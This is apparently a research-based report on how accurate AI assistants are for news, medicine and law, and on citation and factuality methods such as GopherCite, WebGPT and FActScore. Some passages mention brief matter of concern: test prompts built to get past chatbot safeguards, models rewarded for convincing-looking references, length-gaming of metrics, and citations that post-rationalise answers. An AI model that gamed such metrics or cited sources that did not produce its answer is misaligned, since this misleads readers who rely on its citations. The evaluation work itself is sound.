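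Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February. They found that 49% used chatbots, about a quarter used them daily, and about four in ten used them to search for information. About half of adults under 50 used them for this, compared with 20% of those aged 65 and over. More people, 60%, said they read the AI summaries that search engines place above their links.

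Most American adults read AI-written answers at least occasionally. But Pew asked whether people ever use each tool, so someone who asks ChatGPT one question a month and searches Google ten times a day would count as a user of both.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 1% called AI their main source of news. That 1% can make up at most a tenth of the weekly users. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, 54% used social media and video networks for news, 52% used television and 51% used news sites and apps.

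Among the youngest respondents, 17% used assistants for news weekly, compared with 5% of the oldest. The growth came mostly from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe. Use was not rising in Britain or the United States, according to Press Gazette. In a Pew poll covered in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 1% of Americans said they turn first to a chatbot when news breaks, compared with 36% who turn to a preferred news organisation and 28% to a search engine.

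In 2026, the general public therefore does not get most of its information through assistants, and no age group comes close to getting most of its news that way. Some heavy users could be relying on assistants for most of their everyday questions, since these surveys did not cover which source people use most for information other than news.

The 1% figure may still understate how much influence assistants have. A third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess whether a source is reliable, so an assistant can affect how much they trust a newspaper they read elsewhere. But chatbot use is highest among people who follow the news most closely, so early users are probably the people best able to notice a mistake. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the most intensive news consumers use chatbots, compared with 7% of those who get news once a day.

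### Failure rates from 7% to 90%

Organisations that audit chatbots' news answers have reported very different results. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites, published *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Forum AI, a company led by a former head of news partnerships at Meta, described its audit in *Introducing NewsBench*. The American broadcaster NPR ran a test with NewsGuard for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

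| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, October 2025 | News and current affairs, in 14 languages | Any significant issue, including poor sourcing | 45% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten false claims in the news | Repeating the claim | More than 28% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | The US midterm elections | A factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet | 90% |
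| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions based on state propaganda | No challenge to the false claim anywhere in the answer | 7% |

The failure rates vary largely because the definitions of failure differ. Under Forum AI's rule, an accurate answer fails if it leans towards one party, and experts can disagree about whether it does. NPR's rule is much more lenient, because an answer could contain several mistakes and still pass.

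The EBU's figure, too, counts answers with poor sourcing as well as false ones. Journalists from 22 broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*. Sourcing problems were the most common. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 31% of answers had missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, while 20% had major accuracy problems such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini raised the overall figure, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

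One in five is still a high rate of major error for news, and journalists are well placed to spot such errors. They also have an interest in the result, since assistants compete with their employers for readers. The EBU reports that the share of answers in the BBC's sample with significant issues fell from 51% in a similar BBC study earlier in 2025 to 37% in this one.

NewsGuard's figures appear to show the reverse, with the share of answers repeating a false claim rising from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. But chatbots had also stopped refusing to answer. They declined 31% of NewsGuard's questions in 2024 and none in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. NewsGuard sorts answers into false claims, refusals and debunks, so the remainder must be debunks:

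August 2024: 100% − 18% − 31% = 51%

August 2025: 100% − 35% − 0% = 65%

Users therefore got more falsehoods and more corrections. Among the questions that chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, so the chatbots became somewhat less reliable, but not twice as unreliable. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that the companies had given chatbots access to the web, which made some answers more accurate but exposed others to unreliable pages.

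These audits are also small, and their results vary a lot from month to month. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) records that the combined rate of false claims and refusals fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July, but the products are unlikely to have improved that much in a month. The rate is also an average across products that differ widely. In August 2025 the rate was 10% for Anthropic's Claude, 40% for ChatGPT and 57% for Inflection's Pi, according to Euronews (2025).

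How often chatbots repeat false claims also depends on how the question is worded. NewsGuard puts each claim to a chatbot in several ways, including one that imitates a propagandist trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Most people never ask questions like that, so the average probably overstates how often they would see false claims. The language of the question can matter too. In a separate test of pro-China claims, NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated them 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin.

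### Are chatbots worse than search engines?

None of those failure rates shows whether people would be better informed without an assistant. Someone who doesn't ask ChatGPT will often search Google instead, and the results can be wrong too. NPR's test is valuable because it compared the two.

NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each one, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv and Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine, the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. Leading questions are a hard test because the model has to contradict the user to give a good answer. All six chatbots did contradict the user about the monastery.

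NPR checked whether each answer opened correctly, analysed the claim accurately at some point and reached the right conclusion. About three quarters of the chatbots' answers did all three. Complete failures made up 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7%) and 18 of 120 pages of search results (15%), according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

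The remaining 33 or so chatbot answers were partly right. In one, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Only in the sixth paragraph did the answer mention that Meta AI could not find official confirmation. A hurried reader would probably have believed the story.

But NPR graded the search engines at least as generously. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so a page with nine false links and one sound one passed, even though a reader might well have clicked on a false one. The chatbots' advantage could therefore be larger in practice than in NPR's counts. The main weakness is that there were only 15 narratives, so a few that happened to be hard for search engines could account for much of the difference.

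AI summaries did worse than both. They corrected the false narrative most of the time, but left it unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. This is worrying because more Americans read summaries than search with chatbots, and NPR notes that Google's users cannot turn them off. But the products differed greatly. Google's summaries, which people are most likely to see, appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed.

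Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links. The first point is fair, so it would be wrong to apply the 7% to ordinary questions. But the rarity of the questions doesn't explain why chatbots did better on them than search engines did.

An experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which measured what people learned, supports a similar conclusion. Participants researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and researchers tested their beliefs before and after. AISI reports that knowledge rose by almost exactly the same amount in both groups, even when the researchers had told the chatbot to be more persuasive. The experiment was too short to measure the effects of years of reliance. Still, together with NPR's result, it is good evidence that switching from search to a chatbot doesn't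 generally leave people worse informed.

### Breaking news and everyday questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reached a much less favourable conclusion in August 2026. Starting in February, its staff asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutral questions about claims the charity was about to debunk. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months, 33 before its articles came out and six afterwards. Several models labelled a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window as real, and Grok misidentified a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia as an Iranian attack on Tel Aviv. Full Fact did not say how many answers it collected, so its count doesn't give an error rate and can't be compared with NPR's.

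The timing made the test especially difficult, because just before a fact-check appears, the web may contain the false claim and little else. Research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, which Abu-Fadel describes, found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had already addressed and 76% of the rest. After Full Fact published its article, every model that had misjudged the Ryanair picture got it right, although two Gemini models continued to identify a fake picture of Earth from space as genuine.

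Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 concerned pictures or video, and OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts instead of the image files. Full Fact had also used the companies' developer channels, and two of its three Gemini models belonged to an older generation. Google said that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the web contained more corrections, so we can't infer how the website would have answered at the time of the original test.

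Models did better on more settled subjects in another test by the same charity. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood on the more sensitive questions. The usual problems were outdated information and rules from one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied everywhere.

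Mistakes like these can cost people money. The British consumer group Which? found that Copilot and Google's summaries quoted capital gains tax rates that had stopped applying in October 2024, and that ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist. In another test, Which? found that Copilot wrongly said passengers were always entitled to a full refund when a flight was cancelled or delayed. Which? did not follow anyone who acted on these answers.

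### Medical advice

Researchers have to study people using chatbots to find out whether the chatbots help or harm them. Bean, Payne and colleagues did this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a randomised experiment with 1,298 people. Each participant read a short medical scenario, then had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as see a doctor or call an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, most often a search engine.

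| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group. The models clearly had the medical knowledge, but most of it was lost in the conversations. Participants often left out important details, and they did not reliably pick the correct condition when a model suggested it among several. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. This is very close to the hangover example that Weidinger and colleagues invented in 2021.

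The participants were not actually ill, and the models date from 2024. A newer model might close much of the gap if it asked more questions before answering, but greater medical knowledge alone probably would not, because the models already scored 94.9% on the first task.

The result also limits what we can conclude from the news audits, because the auditors wrote clear questions and graded the answers themselves. It seems to differ from AISI's finding that people learned as much from chatbots as from search, probably because a political question has the same answer whoever asks it, whereas medical advice depends on facts that only the patient can supply. Someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back, and doesn't think to mention that they take warfarin, may get an answer that is correct for most people but dangerous for anyone on that drug.

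### Invented cases in court

Written court rulings are the best record of people acting on hallucinations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide database of rulings that deal with such material, and it had passed 500 cases by November 2025. Many involve people representing themselves.

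This count is a minimum, since it includes only the inventions that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. It also doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. If more people used models or judges looked harder, the count could keep rising even if models invented fewer cases per question.

Lawyers are trained to check their sources and can lose their licences if they mislead a court, yet some of them still did not look up the cases. An opponent in court has a strong reason to read a filing closely, but when a patient takes a chatbot's advice at home, usually nobody else has a similar reason to check it.

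## How is a model made to answer from sources and cite them?

A model that writes from memory can name a court case that never existed, because nothing links the name to a document. Between December 2021 and September 2022, OpenAI, Google and DeepMind published systems designed to supply that link. DeepMind's GopherCite, from March 2022, is no longer current, but it is the easiest to follow from question to citation because Menick and colleagues documented every stage.

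### GopherCite step by step

GopherCite sent the user's question to Google Search unchanged, and its model wrote up to 64 candidate answers from the top pages. For each candidate, GopherCite gave the model the question and as much of one page as would fit in its input, taking the pages in turn.

Each candidate answer was a single string of text containing a claim, the title of a page and a quotation from that page. Fixed punctuation marked where each part began and ended. For a question about Scooby-Doo, the claim was "A Great Dane dog", the title came from the page about the series, and the quotation was a sentence listing the characters.

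The program detected the start of a quotation from the punctuation. From then on, it set the probability of any word that would depart from the retrieved text to zero, a technique called constrained decoding. A quotation that had reached "This Saturday-morning cartoon series" could continue with "featured", the next word on the page, but not with a date that the page did not contain. Without the constraint, the largest model copied its quotations perfectly about 75% of the time. Constrained decoding prevents the copying errors in the remaining quarter, but it can't stop a model from quoting something irrelevant.

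No good collection of examples existed for teaching the model this format, so the researchers showed Gopher, the underlying model, a few samples and had it write tens of thousands of answers. Paid raters picked out the good ones, and the researchers trained the model briefly on about 5,000 of these.

The raters then compared pairs of answers and chose the one they preferred. They also marked an answer as plausible if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation, and as supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The researchers trained a reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs to predict these judgements.

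They used the reward model's scores for reranking, which means showing the user only the highest-scoring candidate. They also used the scores in reinforcement learning, to train the model to write higher-scoring candidates. A penalty for moving too far from the earlier model kept the new one from writing the same high-scoring kind of answer every time.

### Why the order of answer and evidence matters

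GopherCite wrote its claim before its quotation. Menick and colleagues expressed this as a product of two probabilities, where c stands for the retrieved pages:

P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(evidence | answer, question, c)

The first factor on the right is the probability of the answer given the question and the pages. The second is the probability of the quotation given the question, the pages and the answer. Putting the answer first was a design choice, since probability theory equally allows the reverse order. Because the model writes the answer before the quotation, the pages in its input can influence the answer, but the quotation can't.

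Suppose someone asks whether coffee is bad for the heart, and the page describes one study that found harm and several that found none. If the model begins with "Yes" 30% of the time, and quotes the study that found harm in 90% of those cases, then 27% of its candidate answers (0.3 × 0.9) will pair a doubtful "Yes" with a genuine quotation that supports it. The reward model might well score these highly, because it received the quotation without the rest of the page.

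The quotation can't affect what the model writes as its answer, but reranking lets it affect which answer the user sees. The reward model scores the claim and the quotation together, so an answer with a convincing quotation has an advantage over one without.

### How well GopherCite worked

The table below shows how often raters judged an answer both plausible and supported. The researchers used 115 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that Wikipedia can answer, and 121 from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

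| Version | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on examples, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Trained on examples, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| With reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| With reinforcement learning, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Reference answers and evidence from people | 83.5% | – |

Choosing among 64 candidates improved the results more than reinforcement learning did. Combining the two methods did not always improve the results further, possibly because reinforcement learning made the candidates more alike and left less to choose from. With so few questions, each figure has a margin of error of about six to eight points, so the difference between 80.0% and 74.8% may be due to chance.

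GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when its best candidate answer scored below a threshold. When it declined the least certain 30% of questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose to about 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5. For every 100 Natural Questions, it would give roughly 63 good answers and seven bad ones, compared with 80 and 20 if it answered everything. Declining therefore removes 13 bad answers but also 17 good ones, which is probably worthwhile for medical questions but not for trivia.

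These scores measure whether evidence supports an answer, and Menick and colleagues warned that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". They pointed to TruthfulQA, where far more of GopherCite's answers were rated as supported than were true. On the same test, plain Gopher, which cited nothing, gave true and informative answers 21.2% of the time and GopherCite 22.2%, so learning to cite made almost no difference. GopherCite tried to answer more of the questions, and the share of its answers that were true, including unhelpful ones, was lower, at 22.4% compared with Gopher's 31.0%.

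The need for a quotation helps explain this. Hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a quotation supporting the true answer is hard to find, while the slogan is easy to find. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. It did better when asked how much of the brain people use, a question on which many pages debunk the common myth. A single short quotation also can't establish some true claims, such as that no US president was an AI researcher.

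### WebGPT, LaMDA and Sparrow

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI system that collected evidence before writing an answer. GPT-3 was given a text-only browser with commands to search Bing, follow links, scroll and save passages. It then received the question and its saved passages and wrote a longer answer with numbered references to them. The model learned by imitating about 6,000 recordings of people using the browser, and a reward model trained on comparisons between answers then picked the best of 64. Raters preferred these answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, far better than GopherCite, though the size of the gap is uncertain because the two teams tested differently. Nakano and colleagues thought WebGPT repeated fewer popular misconceptions than GPT-3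 because Bing filtered its results and their own instructions favoured reliable sources. This may also help to explain the gap with GopherCite, which accepted whatever Google returned. Nakano and colleagues also recognised that they were rewarding the model for references that raters would find convincing, a worry that Gabriel and colleagues repeated in 2024.

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) explain in *LaMDA* that Google's model drafted a reply without searching, then wrote search queries about the draft, received short results and revised the reply, adding a citation. In one conversation, the draft claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. The search results did not support this, and the final reply instead mentioned her Japanese flower arranging and linked to a gallery's page. The researchers trained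 LaMDA to do this without reinforcement learning, using the work of crowdworkers who researched its claims with the same tools and corrected its replies. Known sources supported 73.2% of its replies that made claims about the world. Of the replies that needed a citation, 65% had one, but it was only a web address, so readers had to find the relevant passage themselves.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) presents DeepMind's Sparrow, which extended GopherCite's approach to whole conversations. For each reply, Sparrow wrote four candidates without searching and four after a search, each using one web page fragment of up to 500 characters. If the top-ranked candidate used a fragment, the user saw it beside the reply. Readers could then inspect all the web text behind that answer, which is rarely possible now. The researchers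 trained Sparrow by reinforcement learning on raters' preferences and on 23 rules, such as a ban on financial advice. Raters judged 78% of its answers with evidence to be plausible and supported. Searching may have made some rules harder to follow, because Sparrow often found convincing pages to support medical advice it was not supposed to give.

### How assistants search in 2026

Current assistants work more like WebGPT than GopherCite because the model itself issues the search commands. At each point it can output either a reply or another query. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined this process in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, using 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent the same 1,000 prompts to a model from each company through its API.

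The models differed widely in how often they searched. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of the 1,000 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The companies' written instructions explain only part of such differences. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions meant for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat made.

A model that doesn't search may give an outdated answer. In the donated conversations, models searched more often for questions about travel than for questions about health, where a mistake could do more damage. But searching doesn't always improve answers. With search switched off, GPT-5.3-chat's average factuality score fell from 3.50 to 2.81 out of 5 on the prompts for which it had chosen to search, while Claude's rose slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41. Language models assigned the scores and often disagreed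 with human raters, so Claude's small rise may not be a real difference, though GPT-5.3-chat's larger drop is more likely to be.

The model then writes its search queries. The assistants averaged between 1.8 queries per prompt (Claude) and 4.6 (Grok), and sent them all at once or one after another. They condensed long prompts into short queries, drew on earlier parts of the conversation, and added names, dates and places as results came back. Drawing on earlier messages is useful if, for example, a patient asking about ibuprofen mentioned warfarin ten messages ago. If the model leaves warfarin out of its query, the search engine will probably return general advice that is unsafe for this patient.

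The search engine also limits which sources the model can use. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's. Two people who ask different assistants the same question may therefore get answers from quite different parts of the web, probably without knowing it.

Finally, the model writes its answer and cites some of the pages. ChatGPT received about 43 results per prompt and cited around four. In answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims were supported only by retrieved pages that the answer did not cite. Other claims matched no retrieved page and may have come from the model's memory. Readers can't tell these kinds of claims apart because they all appear in the same fluent paragraph.

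### Citing during or after writing

An assistant can add citations as it writes or in a separate step after drafting, and the finished answer may look the same either way. Citing during writing takes one pass but depends on the model following the citation format correctly, according to *C²-Cite* (2026). Adding citations afterwards works with models that have had no special training but requires a second round of processing.

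*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches, mostly with a small model of 8 billion parameters. On a set of fact-checking claims, the most advanced method for citing during writing scored 94% for citation correctness but included only 27% of the expected sources. Its counterpart for citing afterwards scored 75% for correctness and included 74% of the expected sources. On another set, citing afterwards was better on both measures. Retrieval made more difference than timing. On the fact-checking claims, it raised the correctness of citations added during writing from 27% to 77%, presumably because a model without documents has to remember its sources. Much larger models might narrow the gap between the two approaches, so these results are a weak guide to which one a company should choose today.

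### Did the source cause the answer?

A page can support an answer without having influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and helped cause it. If a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then finds a page that supports this, the citation is correct but not faithful. The researchers call this post-rationalisation. It can also produce wrong citations, for example if the model cites a page about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

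To see whether this happens, they tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents. They took short phrases that the model had already cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents without meaningful context, and asked the same questions again. The model cited the altered document for the phrase in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was one the model had judged relevant but had not cited.

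The experiment shows that a model can cite a document because a few words match, so it is risky to treat a citation as a record of how the model reached its answer. The 57% rate of post-rationalised citations should not be generalised to ordinary use, because the researchers planted the phrases to induce such citations and tested only one model, which is now more than two years old.

Whether a model's answer came from the page it cites may not matter much to someone checking a single fact. If the page gives Berlin as Germany's capital, the reader can rely on the page. It matters more when sources disagree, because a model that already has an answer may cite the one page that agrees and omit four that don't. One way to test whether a document caused an answer is to change the relevant fact in the document and run the question again. If the answer and citation both stay the same, the document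 probably wasn't the cause.

Searching after drafting an answer can still be valuable if the model can then revise the answer. LaMDA wrote its claim about Miró before searching, then dropped it when the search found no support. An assistant that only attaches links to a finished draft cannot make such corrections.

### When several models write one report

In deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long cited report, a citation can go wrong in more places. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three leading open-source systems. In each, one component condenses web pages, another turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Each component works largely from what the previous one wrote, so a link lost early may never be recovered.

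The researchers compared sampled sentences with the material that the component had received. They counted a sentence as a mistake if that material did not support it, if it relied on a note without a source, or if it had lost its own citation or kept too few. A sentence counted as a mistake may therefore still be true. A language model classified the sentences, and its labels exactly matched those of human judges on 76% of sentences.

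Components that handled one page at a time did well. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the excerpts taken from single pages were faulty, compared with 62.0% of sentences in summaries that combined all the pages from a search. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's finished reports. About 31% of those were hallucinations, and the rest were citation problems.

These results suggest keeping the original text available for longer, and Hirsch and colleagues tried this. They gave the orchestrator raw excerpts instead of the rewritten notes and, separately, told it not to use information without a source. With these changes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by about 5%, and the reports did not get worse in other ways.

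## How are factuality and grounding measured in long answers?

Hirsch and colleagues used a language model to label each sentence in research reports, and most tests of long answers now work similarly. A program splits the answer into atomic claims, each a short statement of one fact. It then looks for evidence on each claim and judges whether the evidence supports it.

### FActScore and its biographies

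*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) made this procedure popular. It evaluates individual claims because a sentence is often only partly right. "Ada Lovelace was an English mathematician born in 1820" contains three claims, and only the year is wrong (she was born in 1815). In the biographies that ChatGPT wrote for the study, sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

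The researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, and paid annotators to compare each claim with Wikipedia. An answer's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. A system's FActScore is its average score over the questions it did not decline to answer. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based assistant Perplexity 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Perplexity lost more points for irrelevant material, often copied from search results, than for unsupported claims.

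Min and colleagues assumed that the source either clearly supports a claim or doesn't, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Advice about a drug would not meet these assumptions. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close, but when the researchers rechecked 30 of Perplexity's claims that had been labelled unsupported, they found three labelling errors and one claim on which Wikipedia was inconsistent. Another seven were labelled unsupported mainly because Wikipedia didn't mention something it probably would have mentioned if it were true.

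Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a language model reads retrieved Wikipedia passages and judges each claim. With the best choice of judge for each system, its scores, averaged over many answers, came within two percentage points of the human ones. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than a judge based on the smaller model LLaMA, but it mostly erred by approving unsupported claims, so its scores tended to be too high. The LLaMA judge's mistakes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. An automatic judge can therefore rank systems well and still be unreliable on individual claims.

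The bigger gap in FActScore is that it measures only precision, the share of an answer's claims that are right. Two small models, Alpaca and Vicuna, both scored about 40%, although Vicuna's biographies contained about 46 facts each and Alpaca's 17. Min and colleagues also give the example of an accurate but short biography of Mary I of England that leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

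### LongFact, SAFE and the length of an answer

In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended the method to other subjects with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, and SAFE, a program that uses Google Search to check the claims in each answer. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that before checking the claims, SAFE replaces vague references such as "he" with names, so that each claim makes sense alone, and drops claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question.

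Wei and colleagues also added a measure of recall, meaning how much of what belongs in the answer is there. They set a target number of supported claims, K, and combined recall with precision:

precision = S / N

recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If S is zero, F1@K is zero. Otherwise, it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. The table shows three hypothetical answers with K set to 64.

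| Answer | Supported claims (S) | All claims (N) | Precision | Recall | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Medium | 40 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.70 |
| Long | 64 | 100 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The five-claim answer has the highest precision, but the long answer has the highest F1@64, even though it contains 36 unsupported claims and the medium answer contains only 10.

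Because F1@K favours length, a model trained to maximise it would gain by adding some claims that were more likely to be wrong than right. As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (N + K), so adding one more claim raises the expected score whenever the chance that the claim is supported exceeds S / (N + K). For the medium answer, that threshold is 40/114, or 35%. Such claims might be tolerable in a list of films to look up, but not in medical advice.

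The choice of K is also questionable because researchers usually set it to the median number of claims in the answers of the models they are comparing, so an answer's score depends on how much other models write. The medium answer would score 0.89 if K were 32. If adding wordier models raised K to 64, the same answer would score 0.70. Song and colleagues saw length affect the scores of two versions of GPT-3.5. The version that wrote about 16 sentences per answer averaged 56.0, and the one that wrote about nine averaged 43.5. They called it debatable whether longer answers should always be preferred.

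### Unsupported does not mean false

Song and colleagues instead criticized SAFE for extracting claims that nobody could usefully check, such as "3.2 is a number" or "I am 1000% better". It also split a remark that Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world into four overlapping claims, including that Longwood House is a place. A single statement could then count four times.

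The program VeriScore extracts only claims about a specific event or state that reliable sources could confirm, and uses the neighbouring sentences to work out what each claim refers to. Human raters preferred its extracted claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. VeriScore then enters each claim into Google, and a language model judges it from the titles and snippets of up to ten results. Researchers still use the method with newer models as checkers; *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5.

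The snippets often don't settle whether a claim is true. When people checked 320 claims against this kind of evidence, they judged 176 supported, nine contradicted and 135 inconclusive. VeriScore combines the last two groups into "unsupported", so about 94% of the claims in that category were inconclusive rather than contradicted. One inconclusive claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No snippet mentioned both the tigers and the period, but a historian might have been able to confirm the claim.

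A low precision score can mean that the search was poor. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) tested newer models on biographies of the same 183 people that Min and colleagues had used, and GPT-4o-mini's precision was only 13.3%, about a quarter of the original ChatGPT's. The gap is probably due to the search rather than to a less accurate model, because Jafari and colleagues compared all its claims with documents retrieved once for the whole question, whereas the earlier annotators could look through Wikipedia for each claim. Scores from two such tests are not comparable, even when the questions are the same.

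### Measuring whether a source supports a statement

Tests of grounding don't require an open-ended search, because they compare an answer only with documents the system was given or cited. Checking only whether a sentence has a citation is a poor substitute for this comparison. In biographies written by Perplexity, Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

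*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, Google, 2021) defines when a statement is "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. The system must supply a source P with its statement s, and an ordinary reader must be willing to affirm "According to P, s". Suppose a chatbot says that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out, and cites a paragraph that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The statement passes because the reader can work out his age from the two dates.

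If the chatbot says only "he was 25 years old", annotators first have to work out what the sentence means from the rest of the conversation. They skip statements they can't interpret. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether statements were true, and left the quality of the source to other measures.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned this idea into an automatic test called ALCE. It has 3,000 questions, and systems answer them with citations to passages, most of them about 100 words long. A separate model decides whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. ALCE uses these decisions to compute two scores:

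- **Citation recall** is the share of statements that have at least one citation and that the cited passages, taken together, fully support.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that are useful. A citation fails if its passage cannot support the statement alone and the other cited passages support it without any help. It also fails if the statement's citations do not support it even when taken together.

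Suppose an answer about American independence has three sentences. The first gives the date of the declaration and cites passage A, which includes that date, and passage B, which is about decolonisation in general. The second gives the date of the peace treaty and cites passage C, which confirms it. The third has no citation. Citation recall is two out of three, because citations support only the first two sentences. Citation precision is also two out of three, because passage B does not help support the first sentence.

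A system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, so ALCE also scores whether the text is fluent and contains the expected answer. One remaining weakness is its treatment of partial support. If passage A supports a whole sentence and passage B supports half of it, B counts as irrelevant, although a careful reader might welcome the second source.

ChatGPT's results show why correctness and citation need separate scores. On one set of questions, its answers included 40.4% of the expected short answers when it was given retrieved passages, and 38.3% when it answered without them and a program added citations afterwards. But citation recall was 73.6% in the first case and 26.7% in the second. These results come from 2023 models, so live products need their own audits.

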